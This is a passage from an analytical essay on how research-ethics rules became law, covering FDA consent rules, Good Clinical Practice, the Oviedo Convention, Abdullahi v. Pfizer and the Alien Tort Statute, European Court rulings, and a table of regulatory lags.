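The FDA took almost two decades to drop the 1962 law's exceptions to consent from its rules. In 1966, it issued a policy statement that defined and narrowed the law's terms. But in 1978 the FDA's commissioner acknowledged that the agency's forms for investigators did not match its consent rule, and that this might have contributed to violations. In January 1981, a day after HHS issued its revised rules, the FDA adopted consent requirements that were the same in substance as HHS's and left out the exceptions.

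Some drug researchers objected. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981) records one comment arguing that doctors needed a "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that would frighten a patient away from a helpful treatment. On this view, giving an experimental drug mainly as treatment was ordinary medicine, and the FDA was overriding both doctors and Congress.

The agency's reply drew on a report written for the National Commission. The privilege existed so that patients would get treatment they needed, but nobody yet knows whether an experimental drug is a treatment they need. The report also quoted Alexander Capron, who had pointed out that sick patients are usually less able to refuse than healthy volunteers because they depend on the doctor who is asking. This was a reason to tell patients more. The FDA added that courts had been narrowing the privilege since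 1972 even for standard treatment, so it could hardly apply to experiments.

The agency clearly had the better ethical argument. The objection about Congress was harder to answer, because the regulation left out exceptions that were in the statute. The FDA replied that the exceptions reflected medical practice in 1962, and that Congress had wanted consent rules based on the Commission's advice when it dealt with medical devices in 1976. Legislatures rarely revise old research statutes, so agencies confident enough to act this way do much of the updating.

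The two sets of American rules still did not match. The Common Rule let a committee waive consent for some low-risk studies, but the FDA's regulations did not. In 2016 Congress told the FDA to change its rules to match the Common Rule. The agency proposed a waiver in November 2018 and issued the final rule in December 2023, according to Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024).

### Good Clinical Practice and the power of a citation

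A company that tests a drug in several countries wants each regulator to accept the same data. In 1996 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline for this purpose, called Good Clinical Practice. It sets out what sponsors, investigators and ethics committees must do and which records they must keep. Under the third revision, adopted in January 2025, sponsors should match the amount of checking to the risks of the trial.

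The guideline becomes law only when a legislature or ministry cites it, and the citation can be very short. Article 5 of Switzerland's ordinance on drug licensing requires companies to declare that they ran their human studies in accordance with "the recognized rules of 'Good Practice in Clinical Trials'". This made a text that industry had helped to write a condition of selling medicine in Switzerland.

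In *Inadequate ethical controls*, the Swiss campaign group Public Eye argues that governments have picked the weakest code available. It calls Good Clinical Practice a list of procedures and notes that Swiss law does not mention the Declaration of Helsinki. This description understates the guideline, which requires consent and ethics committee approval and traces its ethical principles to the declaration. The group's complaint about enforcement is stronger. Companies certify their own compliance, the regulator does not publish these certifications, and the foreign inspection results the group could find covered manufacturing quality, not how trial participants had fared.

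The European Union has cited both texts. Article 3 of a 2005 directive on good clinical practice required drug trials to follow the 1996 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association had replaced that version five years earlier with one that had stricter wording on placebos. Citing a dated version prevents a private association's later decisions from changing the law, but researchers may then be legally bound to follow a text that the association has abandoned. An undated citation, like the Swiss one, avoids this problem but lets people whom nobody elected change the law.

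The *Clinical Handbook* (2001) of NIAID, the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research, also lists compliance with Good Clinical Practice among its requirements for clinical research. A university doctor with an NIH grant could therefore have to follow a drug-licensing standard even without planning to sell a drug.

### Europe's clinical trial laws

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001 required member states to pass laws making good clinical practice and a prior ethics opinion compulsory for drug trials, whether a company or a university ran them. Because each country wrote its own version, the rules varied. The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, which has applied since 2022, binds researchers directly without national legislation, although countries still organise their own ethics committees.

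Lehtonen (2014), in *The Impact of the Declaration of Helsinki on European Human Rights Development*, compared the regulation with the declaration and the Oviedo Convention and found the same principles in all three. The regulation is by far the most detailed. It requires a qualified member of the research team to interview each person beforehand and explain the risks, the alternatives and the arrangements for compensation in terms a layperson can follow. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason. If a patient cannot legally consent, a representative decides, but the investigator must respect a refusal from any patient who is able to form an opinion.

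Germany never signed the Oviedo Convention, yet the regulation binds German drug researchers directly. It covers only trials of medicines, while the convention covers all biomedical research.

### American grant rules in British hospitals

Stewart's 1966 order mentioned foreign countries only to allow exceptions for Americans training abroad. But British and Swedish researchers also held Public Health Service grants, and they needed ethics committees to keep those grants. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm set up Sweden's first ethics committee in 1966 for this reason.

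Hedgecoe's *A form of Practical Machinery* traces the British side using the archives of the health ministry and the Royal College of Physicians. Several leading teaching hospitals set up makeshift committees as soon as the American memorandum arrived. The College's 1967 recommendation originated in a September 1966 letter from three senior doctors, Desmond Laurence, Tony Dornhorst and Francis Avery Jones. They doubted that such committees would sensibly limit themselves to research "sponsored by a foreign country", and asked the College to consider the whole question.

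The American money explains the timing, but not everything. Laurence later told Maurice Pappworth, the doctor who had denounced British experiments in a 1962 magazine article, that the article had prepared people's minds, including his own. British doctors were already uneasy, and the grant rule gave them a deadline and a model.

At least one committee existed almost solely to satisfy NIH. In 1968 NIH would not pay for an American colonel to work at Britain's National Institute for Medical Research without an ethics review of the project. The Medical Research Council, which funded the institute, created a committee, then closed it in 1970, partly because it had so little to do.

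Britain's ministry liked the idea of committees but did not want hospitals to be responsible for them. Officials worried about interfering with doctors' clinical freedom and about who would be liable if research went wrong. The College had written that hospital authorities had a duty to ensure that research was ethical, but the chief medical officer, George Godber, got its president, Max Rosenheim, to agree that it had meant only that hospitals should provide the machinery. Officials then told teaching hospitals to follow the College committee's intention "rather than their words". The 1968 circular described the hospital committees as informal advisory bodies.

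The Patients' Association complained that hospital administrators acted only on pink circulars, and the ministry's was white. The ministry denied that the colour meant anything. The Association was right in substance, because the ministry had copied the American review committee without the penalty for ignoring it. A British doctor who ignored the committee risked losing funding only if it came from the United States.

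In 1976 an MP asked for compulsory approval of all research on patients. The health minister, David Owen, answered that ethical committees already existed and pointed to the guidance of 1968 and 1975 (Hansard, 1976). The health department issued stronger guidelines in 1991, but the King's Fund Institute, a health-policy research centre, concluded that they lacked enforcement power. The Pharma Letter's *Ethics and Health Care* reported that the institute found some committees neither followed the guidelines nor accepted that they should.

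### Research that neither threat reaches

No US federal law requires informed consent in all research on people, though some states have their own laws, such as California's consent statute. An American surgeon who tests a new operation with private money, using no experimental drug or device, may fall outside both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules. So may a company that tests a diet or a psychological therapy at its own expense. The threat to withhold money or permission works only on those who need one or the other, and this limit will also matter for AI companies.

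Even at Hopkins, OHRP's order did not cover company-funded trials, according to BioCentury's *HHS sanctions Johns Hopkins* (2001). The university voluntarily agreed to stop its privately funded studies under FDA jurisdiction as well.

HHS tried to close part of the gap in 2011 by proposing to apply the Common Rule to every study at an institution that received government funding, even if a drug company paid for the study (Ghose, *An Overhaul for Human Research?*). The final 2017 revision left this out.

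People inside the system most often complain that committees are better at keeping the institution's records in order than at protecting its patients. The Hopkins inspection partly supports this. OHRP found consent forms that many subjects would not have understood, standard wording that was irrelevant to some studies, and approval letters that committees had sent before confirming that researchers had made the required changes. But the missing minutes were a real warning sign, because there had often been no discussion to record. Outside inspectors rely almost entirely on documents, so they can detect a committee that doesn't meet much more easily than one that meets, votes and misses the danger.

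Defenders of flexible rules can point to solid advantages. Five federal officials could inspect a university with 2,400 studies because the university's own committees were supposed to do the daily work. A government body that reviewed every study would need a very large staff. Local reviewers can also question a researcher before anyone is hurt, whereas courts usually act afterwards. Officials can fix a rule without waiting for legislators. Stewart extended his policy to all the Service's awards within five months, and the FDA removed the doctor's discretion by regulation.

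The flexibility also lets officials weaken the rules. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a plan to revise the Common Rule again by widening exemptions for some low-risk research and easing the review of trivial changes to a study. This is meant to reduce the burden on investigators and review boards, and what inspectors found at Hopkins is strong evidence that overloaded committees review badly. APLU, an association of American public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary*.

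Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan that HHS concedes some studies would get less oversight and institutions might apply the changes differently. As of early October, HHS had not published the text of the new exemptions, so outsiders could not tell whether the committee or the researcher would decide if a study qualified.

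## What the treaties bind, and how courts have used them

A surgeon who tests a new operation with private money can fall outside both the grant rules and drug regulation. A treaty could close that gap, because a state that ratifies one takes on a duty to everyone in its territory, whoever pays for the research. But most treaties on human experiments let each state decide how to meet that duty, and they give an injured patient few bodies to complain to.

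### The treaties before bioethics

The first binding international rules on medical experiments came two years after the doctors' trial, in the Geneva Conventions of August 1949. These four treaties protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians during wars between states. The third prohibits medical or scientific experiments on a prisoner of war unless they are part of treating that prisoner, and the fourth has a similar rule for civilians in enemy hands. All four list "biological experiments" among the most serious violations, called grave breaches. A state that has ratified the conventions must make grave breaches a crime, search for suspects, and either try them or hand them over to a country that will.

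International law is rarely more binding than that, and almost every state has accepted it. The rules apply whether or not the prisoner consents. At Nuremberg the defence had asked whether a convict can really volunteer, and the diplomats in Geneva avoided the question by leaving the prisoner's agreement out of the rule. A 1977 protocol prohibits such experiments on detainees "even with their consent".

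But the rules protect only people in the hands of a foreign enemy. The fourth convention would have covered the Polish women on whom SS doctors experimented at Ravensbrück, but not a German woman in the same camp. It does not apply to hospitals in peacetime.

Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits medical or scientific experimentation without free consent. The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant in December 1966, and it entered into force in 1976. As the American judge Barrington Parker recounted in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc.* (2009), a 1955 draft prohibited only experiments "involving risk" that the person's state of health did not require, but the drafters later dropped both qualifications. The final clause was stricter than the World Medical Association's 1964 position, which allowed doctors to skip consent when they thought the truth would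 upset a patient. The diplomats may have chosen the stricter rule because they did not have to treat patients themselves.

Article 7 of the Covenant is one of the few provisions that governments may not suspend even in a national emergency. By 2009 more than 160 states had ratified the Covenant. A committee of 18 experts reviews reports from those states. It also hears complaints from individuals whose governments have accepted a separate protocol, which the United States has not done. In 1984 the committee found that Uruguay had treated a prisoner, Antonio Viana Acosta, inhumanly. He had complained of psychiatric experiments and of tranquilliser injections every two weeks against his will. The committee could ask Uruguay to compensate him but had no power to enforce the request.

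### What the Oviedo Convention requires

The Oviedo Convention came into force on 1 December 1999, once Slovakia, San Marino, Greece, Slovenia and Denmark had provided the five ratifications it needed. The Council of Europe calls it the only legally binding international instrument in biomedicine. That is not literally true, because Article 7 of the Covenant is also binding, but no other treaty covers the whole field.

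The Council of Europe's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* (1997) is a framework treaty. Article 1 requires each party to make whatever changes its own law needs to give effect to the convention. The Council used the same design for its 2024 treaty on artificial intelligence.

The general rule on consent covers treatment as well as research. Before an intervention, a doctor must explain its purpose, nature, consequences and risks, and the patient may withdraw consent at any time. The exceptions are fairly narrow. In an emergency, doctors may do what is medically necessary for the patient. They may treat a serious mental disorder without consent only if serious harm to the patient's health is otherwise likely, and only under legal safeguards that include a right of appeal. A child's opinion counts for more as the child grows up.

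Research has to meet five further conditions under Article 16:

- No alternative of comparable effectiveness exists.
- The risks are not disproportionate to the potential benefits.
- A competent body has approved the project after independent examination of its scientific merit and its ethics.
- The participants know their rights and the legal safeguards.
- They have given express, specific and documented consent.

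The article makes no exception for patients whom the truth might upset. Another article requires researchers to follow "relevant professional obligations and standards" without naming any. Codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki can therefore gain legal weight through a treaty that never cites them, and they keep that weight when their authors revise them.

The hardest provisions concern people who cannot consent, such as small children and patients with advanced dementia. Research on them must normally have the potential to benefit them directly. Article 17 allows an exception for studies that might help other people with the same condition, or of the same age, if the risk and burden are minimal. A legal representative or authority must agree in writing, researchers must have no comparable way to do the study on people who can consent, and the person must not object. Taking an extra blood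 sample from a dementia patient might qualify for the exception.

Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of any descendants. He Jiankui's experiment would have violated it, but China is not a party. In 2022 the Council's bioethics committee reviewed the article in light of newer gene-editing tools and decided against amending it. Article 18 prohibits the creation of human embryos for research.

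The convention lets governments restrict most of its rights for reasons such as public safety or public health, but not those in its articles on research or the genome. No party can therefore lawfully argue that a study's urgency justified skipping consent.

The enforcement clauses are much weaker. A party must provide court protection at short notice, fair compensation for undue damage and "appropriate sanctions", but it chooses the sanctions itself. If the Council's Secretary General asks, it must explain how its law carries out the convention. The convention doesn't require regular reports or let individuals complain to an international body. A party can leave on three months' notice.

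States can also enter reservations to provisions that conflict with a law already in force. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists no reservations to the research articles. Denmark, Croatia, Norway and Switzerland made reservations so that a child could donate bone marrow to a parent, because the convention allows a child to donate only to a brother or sister. Armenia reserved the right to let families with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next. These countries' research law apparently did not conflict with the treaty, which fits the view that the treaty mostly confirmed rules they already had or were ready to adopt.

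The 2005 protocol on biomedical research adds detail to the convention's general rules. It specifies what researchers must tell the ethics committee and the participants, and when they may use a placebo. Under one article, a sponsor or researcher based in a country that has joined the protocol must follow its principles even when the trial takes place in a country that has not. This affects few drug companies, because the countries where the largest ones are based have not joined.

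### Who has joined

| Treaty | Opened | In force | Ratified | Signed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | April 1997 | December 1999 | 31 | 6 |
| Protocol on human cloning | January 1998 | March 2001 | 24 | 9 |
| Protocol on biomedical research | January 2005 | September 2007 | 13 | 10 |

These figures are from 14 November 2025. The Council's chart gives ratification dates for 31 states, and Armenia's is the latest. The Council announced that ratification in October under the headline *Armenia becomes the 30th state to ratify the Oviedo Convention* (2025), so the headline looks like a miscount.

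Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine have signed the convention without ratifying it. Nine member states have never signed: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom. None of the six states outside the Council that could have signed, including the United States, Canada and Japan, did so. The research protocol has fewer parties than the convention. Its 13 parties include Norway, Portugal and Türkiye, but not France, Spain or Switzerland, all of which ratified the convention.

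Germany and Britain stayed out for opposite reasons. German critics thought the exception in Article 17 made the convention too permissive. They argued that a person who cannot consent must never be used as a means of helping others, and that the history of medicine under the Nazis made any weakening of that rule unacceptable. Supporters answered that doctors would learn very little about dementia or newborn babies if they could study only treatments likely to help the participants themselves. In 2016 the Bundestag partly accepted that argument and allowed drug research without direct benefit on adults who could no longer consent but had agreed to it while they still could.

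For Britain, the convention was too restrictive. Since 1990 British law has let licensed scientists create embryos for research, which Article 18 prohibits.

Neither objection legally prevented a signature. Article 27 allows any country to protect patients more strictly than the convention does, so Germany could have joined and kept its own rule. Britain could probably have entered a reservation, since its embryo law was already in force. The obstacle was political, because signing a treaty publicly endorses it. German critics feared that a European minimum would become the normal standard, and a British minister would have had to defend a treaty that banned research Parliament had approved seven years earlier.

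Patients in the two countries have lost less protection than the map suggests, because other laws there already require consent and ethics review for drug trials. The treaty was a poor way to bind states that disagreed with it, because they could decline to join.

### The cloning treaty that failed

European governments could act quickly when they agreed, as they did on the cloning protocol. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Eleven months later, governments began signing a ban on creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The drafters left each country to define "human being". The Netherlands then declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born, which kept research on cloned embryos outside the ban.

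In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to prepare a worldwide treaty against cloning babies. Practically every government opposed cloning babies, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to prohibit cloning embryos for research too. Britain, Belgium and many countries with stem-cell programmes opposed this. Supporters of the wider ban would not accept the narrower one as a first step, because they thought it would imply that destroying cloned embryos was acceptable.

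In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of human cloning for two years, and the full Assembly shortened the delay to one. The talks never recovered. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a declaration that called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The declaration was not binding, and Britain announced that it would continue as before.

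The two sides failed to get a treaty on the point they agreed on because they tied it to one they disputed. The European drafters had avoided this problem by leaving a term undefined, which made their ban possible but less precise.

That October, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights without a vote. It covers consent, privacy, fair access to health care and the protection of future generations. Under the declaration, scientists "should" obtain prior, free, express and informed consent for research. Governments had little reason to oppose it because it creates no duties and contains little about embryos, the subject that had divided the General Assembly. Being non-binding was not enough by itself, since the cloning declaration was also non-binding and 34 countries had voted against it.

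### Abdullahi v. Pfizer

Texts that bind nobody can still matter in court. Nigerian families made the most ambitious attempt to use them against a company.

In 1996, during an epidemic of bacterial meningitis in the northern Nigerian state of Kano, Pfizer sent three American doctors to test its new antibiotic Trovan at a hospital there. With four Nigerian doctors, they enrolled about 200 sick children. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an approved drug. Five children who took Trovan and six who took ceftriaxone died. Others were left blind, deaf, paralyzed or brain-damaged. Meningitis can cause death and all of these injuries on its own, and no court ever established what had caused the injuries.

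The families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001. They alleged that nobody had told them, in English or in Hausa, that their children were in an experiment. They also said that Pfizer had given the comparison group a low dose of ceftriaxone to make Trovan look better, and that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering standard treatment free at the same site. According to the families, the letter approving the trial had been backdated to a day when the hospital had no ethics committee. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said that parents had consented orally.

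No treaty gave the families a right to sue an American company, so they relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had limited new claims under the statute to violations of rules as definite and widely accepted as those recognised in the eighteenth century, such as the ban on piracy. The families therefore had to show that the consent rule had become customary international law, meaning a rule that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

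The trial judge accepted that experimenting without consent violates the law of nations, but he dismissed the case because he found no source that both bound the United States and gave private people a right to sue. In January 2009 an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one.

Parker, who wrote for the majority, thought the trial judge was wrong to test the sources one at a time, because customary law comes from many texts and practices, and even a non-binding declaration can be evidence of it. He started with the Nuremberg judgment and added the Covenant, the Declaration of Helsinki, the Oviedo Convention, UNESCO's declaration, the EU's 2001 directive and the laws of at least 84 countries. He found a rule against testing people without their consent that was at least as concrete as the ban on piracy. He limited it to large-scale testing of the kind the families described, excluding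 a doctor's routine or careless failure to get consent.

The rule also had to concern relations between states, and Parker used evidence from Kano to show that it did. Distrust over the Trovan trial had reportedly contributed to an eleven-month local boycott of polio vaccination, and polio from Nigeria then spread to twenty countries that had been free of it. He also cited, as evidence of international law, the United States' refusal to license a drug on the basis of foreign trials conducted without consent.

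Judge Richard Wesley dissented from nearly all of the majority's reasoning in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc.* He thought the majority had skipped the question of whether international law prohibited a private company from experimenting without consent. He argued that the Covenant places duties on states, that Helsinki is the work of a private association, and that the Nuremberg Code accompanied a criminal verdict, which counts only as a secondary source. In his view, national laws, however numerous, are not international law unless states have agreed on the rule with each other. International law holds private people directly responsible for a few acts, such as piracy and genocide, but even torture normally requires a state's involvement.

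He was particularly critical of the majority's reliance on Oviedo. The majority had counted 34 signatures, but only 22 states had ratified by then, and those did not include France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Russia or the United Kingdom. (Of those six, only France has ratified since.) The convention also opened for signature a year after the Kano trial, so it could not show what the law had been in 1996. The EU directive and UNESCO's declaration also came too late to show this.

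*Does Involuntary Medical Testing by a Corporation Violate International Law?*, a 2009 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, suggested that this argument over what counts as customary law was perhaps the most significant part of the decision. Wesley was right about the dates, but removing the later texts only somewhat weakens the majority's case, since the Nuremberg judgment, the Covenant and many national laws all predated the drug trial. Parker also overstated UNESCO's text when he wrote that it "requires" consent. Wesley's point about companies was more serious. The majority's best answer was that Pfizer had not acted alone, and that American courts could treat it as acting together with a state if Nigerian officials took part in the violation.

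That made the case depend heavily on what the government in Nigeria had done, which the majority discussed in only three paragraphs. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Second Circuit Looks Beyond Complaint to Find State Action Requirement Satisfied* (2010), objected that the court had relied on allegations that first appeared in the families' appeal brief. The original complaints did not claim that any official knew the parents had not consented, and officials who approved the trial had not necessarily approved running it without consent. The comment also warned that judges could offend foreign governments by blaming them for a company's conduct. That risk was small here because Kano and Nigeria's federal government were by then suing Pfizer themselves, for a total of more than $9 billion.

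Kano settled for $75 million in July 2009, including $35 million for victims. That month Pfizer asked the Supreme Court to hear the American case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer lawsuit (re administration of experimental drug in Nigeria, filed in USA)*, the US government's lawyer advised the justices to refuse. They refused in 2010, as Hetland records in the *Saint Louis University Journal of Health Law & Policy*. The families settled in February 2011 on confidential terms and joined a compensation fund in Kano. As Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *Settlement in Abdullahi v. Pfizer* pointed out, the same appeal court had recently ruled in another case that nobody could sue a corporation under the statute, so the families had good reason to settle.

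Lenzer (2011), in *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial*, reported that four families whose children had died each received $175,000, and that the families strongly criticized the settlement. No court ruled on whether Pfizer had obtained consent. The families defeated a motion to dismiss, which was enough to make a settlement worthwhile for Pfizer.

### The Supreme Court shuts the route

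A similar case would be much harder to win today because the Supreme Court has narrowed the Alien Tort Statute since 2009. *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) excluded wrongs committed outside the United States, and *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018) excluded foreign corporations. *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to bring harm abroad within the statute. The Kano families might still have argued that the statute applied because Pfizer had planned the trial in Connecticut.

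Members of the Falun Gong movement sued Cisco, claiming that the American company built a surveillance system that helped Chinese officials find and torture them. On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, six Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create any new right to sue for violations of international norms. The ruling left in place only the claims that lawyers recognized in 1789, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conduct.

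Writing for the majority, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned mainly that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress and that these cases nearly always touch on foreign policy, which judges are badly placed to conduct. She added that the Court itself had never accepted a new claim under the statute. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that if courts may recognise three unwritten claims drawn from international law, the majority had no good reason to stop at three. She thought judges could weigh foreign policy case by case. The Pfizer litigation supports her view that they can, since the US government had no objection to letting it proceed.

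The majority acknowledged in a footnote that few plaintiffs had won final judgments but many had obtained large settlements, and that its ruling would give defendants clarity. After the ruling, people in the Kano families' position can no longer use the threat that produced the families' settlement. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticised the decision in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

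The justices did not decide whether the consent rule is customary international law, so Parker's analysis may still persuade a court in another country. In the United States, foreign trial participants will have to rely mostly on ordinary state law. The Kano families had also sued under Connecticut's product liability and unfair trade statutes, and the appeal court had revived those claims along with the others. Congress could create a new right to sue, as it did for torture victims in 1991.

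### How the European Court borrows from Oviedo

The European Court of Human Rights, also part of the Council of Europe, hears complaints under the older European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment and protects private life but contains no rule on medical consent. The judges consult the Oviedo Convention to work out what those general terms require of a hospital.

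In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights used the Oviedo Convention in a case against Britain, which had never signed it. Doctors in Portsmouth had given diamorphine to a severely disabled boy, David Glass, against his mother's clear objections and without asking a court. The Court ruled that this violated his right to private life. It found British law consistent with Oviedo's standards on consent, but the hospital had not followed that law. Four years later, in a case about trade unions, the Court stated explicitly that it may take account of treaties the accused state has not ratified.

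Oviedo played a larger part in a case the Court decided in 2011. Hospital staff in eastern Slovakia had sterilised a young Roma woman during a caesarean in August 2000, after getting her signature while she was in labour. Slovakia had been the first country to ratify Oviedo, which had entered into force there nine months before the operation. The Court referred to Oviedo's consent rule, found that the woman had suffered inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded her €31,000. The judgment was binding, but the Court could issue it only because the facts also breached the older convention.

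Such cases mostly concern medical treatment. One of the few about research came from Russia, which never signed Oviedo. In 2015 the Court found that Russia had violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, partly because a psychiatric hospital had enrolled a patient in a study of a new antipsychotic drug without his consent. The judges called this unacceptable in the light of international standards. Russia stopped being a member of the Council in 2022.

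Oviedo can also support a government's case. Adelina Parrillo wanted to donate embryos left over from her fertility treatment to science, but Italian law prohibited it. The Court upheld the ban in 2015. It noted that European texts on embryo research, including Oviedo's Article 18, mostly set limits, and it left Italy wide discretion. In 2024 the Court drew on Oviedo's articles about consent and previously expressed wishes when it ruled against Spain, where doctors had given blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had refused it in writing.

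The Court can interpret the Oviedo Convention directly only by giving an advisory opinion, which governments or the convention's committee may request. Nobody requested one for twenty years, until the committee asked in December 2019 what "protective conditions" a state must provide before doctors treat a mental disorder without consent. The committee was drafting a protocol on compulsory psychiatric care, and disability organisations and UN experts opposed the protocol.

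In September 2021 the Court refused to answer. It accepted that it could give opinions on Oviedo, but held that this question was outside its power. Oviedo left states to set the protective conditions in their own law, and the judges did not think they could specify a minimum in the abstract. They also did not want an advisory opinion to restrict how they decided later complaints about compulsory treatment under the older convention. That caution is understandable in a court whose main job is deciding complaints, but it leaves the governments bound by Oviedo to interpret its vaguest phrases.

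## How long each step took

Governments began signing the Oviedo Convention in 1997, and nobody has yet settled what some of its phrases require. Research ethics law is slow, but it is hard to say how slow. Depending on where the count starts and stops, a rule took anywhere from three months to sixty years to become law. It helps to keep four clocks apart:

- Code to rule: from a code's publication to the first rule on research in a country that a public authority could enforce.
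- Scandal to statute: from the day the public learned of a scandal to the adoption of a law that responded to it.
- Code to treaty: from a code's publication to the entry into force of a treaty on the same subject.
- Opening to force: from the day governments could first sign a treaty to the day it bound anyone.

In the table, figures with a decimal come from dates known at least to the month. Whole numbers come from subtracting one year from another and can be wrong by almost a year.

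| Clock | Case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code to rule | United States | Nuremberg Code, 19 Aug 1947 | Grant rule, 8 Feb 1966 | 18.5 |
| Code to rule | France | Nuremberg Code | Huriet–Sérusclat Act, 20 Dec 1988 | 41.3 |
| Code to rule | New Zealand | Nuremberg Code | Bill of Rights Act, 1990 | 43 |
| Code to rule | Denmark | Nuremberg Code | Ethics committee act, 24 June 1992 | 44.8 |
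| | **Median of 4** | | | **42** |
| Scandal to statute | US, thalidomide | July 1962 | 10 Oct 1962 | 0.2 |
| Scandal to statute | US, Tuskegee | 25 July 1972 | 12 July 1974 | 2.0 |
| Scandal to statute | China, gene-edited babies | Nov 2018 | Dec 2020 | 2.1 |
| Scandal to statute | Britain, Alder Hey | 2001 | 2004 | 3 |
| Scandal to statute | France, Milhaud affair | 1985 | 20 Dec 1988 | 3 |
| Scandal to statute | Japan, valsartan | 2013 | April 2017 | 4 |
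| Scandal to statute | New Zealand, cervical cancer | June 1987 | 20 Oct 1994 | 7.3 |
| | **Median of 7** | | | **3** |
| Code to treaty | Civil and political rights covenant | Declaration of Helsinki, June 1964 | March 1976 | 11.8 |
| Code to treaty | Oviedo Convention | Declaration of Helsinki | 1 Dec 1999 | 35.5 |
| Code to treaty | Oviedo research protocol | Declaration of Helsinki | Sept 2007 | 43.2 |
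| | **Median of 3** | | | **35.5** |
| Opening to force | Oviedo research protocol | Jan 2005 | Sept 2007 | 2.6 |
| Opening to force | Oviedo Convention | 4 April 1997 | 1 Dec 1999 | 2.7 |
| Opening to force | Oviedo cloning protocol | Jan 1998 | March 2001 | 3.1 |
| Opening to force | Civil and political rights covenant | Dec 1966 | March 1976 | 9.3 |
| | **Median of 4** | | | **2.9** |

### Code to rule: mostly waiting

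In the United States, the Surgeon General's grant rule came 18 years, 5 months and 20 days after the Nuremberg verdict. Congress put review boards into a statute on 12 July 1974, almost 27 years after the verdict. If the consent clause in the 1962 drug law counts as the first enforceable rule, that step took 15 years instead of 18, though the clause let doctors decide when to ignore it.

The other three countries took more than twice as long as the American grant rule did, but they spent very little of that time writing laws. American officials started discussing a grant rule in late 1963 and had one a little over two years later. In the sixteen years before those discussions, they considered adopting a code once and gave up the idea.

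Denmark waited longer, taking no step toward a statute until 39 years after the Nuremberg Code. According to Kamper-Jørgensen (2003), in *Det videnskabsetiske komitésystem*, Danish researchers set up voluntary ethics committees in 1980, based on the Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. In November 1986 a minister promised to look into whether experiments on people needed a law. *Forskning på mennesket* (Sundhedsministeriet, 1989) records that the health minister appointed an expert committee on 1 November 1988, and the committee reported the next year. A bill introduced in April 1991 ran out of time, but it was reintroduced in October and passed in June 1992, less than six years after the minister's promise.

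Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om et videnskabsetisk komitésystem og behandling af biomedicinske forskningsprojekter* (1991), a bill on research ethics committees, gives the Danish government's reasons for legislating. The committees had more and more projects to review, their powers were unclear, and the Declaration of Helsinki did not legally bind researchers. The government did not cite a scandal. It thought it could probably have fixed each practical problem by amending the existing agreement, but that a law would deal with all of them better.

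France's national law on research ethics committees is three and a half years older than Denmark's. Kamper-Jørgensen calls the Danish act the first such law anywhere, but the Danish government's notes to the bill mention that France already had one.

In France, too, 35 years passed before the first official draft in the early 1980s, and the law followed about six years later. The median lag of 42 years therefore mostly measures the time before governments tried to legislate. It also depends heavily on which code the count starts from. Counted from the Declaration of Helsinki, the four lags shrink to 1.7, 24.5, 26 and 28 years, and the median falls to 25.

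### Scandal to statute: about three years

Congress passed the National Research Act thirteen days short of two years after the Tuskegee story appeared. This is the best-known lag in the field, and it is shorter than the three-year median of the seven cases. The quickest response, to thalidomide, took three months because Senator Kefauver already had a bill before Congress.

The French case shows how much a lag depends on the starting date. Léchopier (2004), in *L'émergence de normes pour la recherche biomédicale*, traced the law to a contradiction. A European directive of May 1975 required companies to test drugs on people, including healthy volunteers, before selling them. But French courts tended to treat giving a healthy person an experimental drug as a crime, so the trials went on more or less in secret. In 1982 the head of the health ministry's pharmacy division described the problem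 in a report, and a draft law followed.

The government dropped that draft in 1985, the same year as the Milhaud affair, a public row over an experiment on a patient in a vegetative state. Léchopier found that doctors and drug companies then pushed for a law partly because they feared another scandal. Another followed in March 1988, when a member of parliament asked the health minister about an experiment done on a brain-dead man purely for forensic purposes (Gougy, 1988). The law passed that December.

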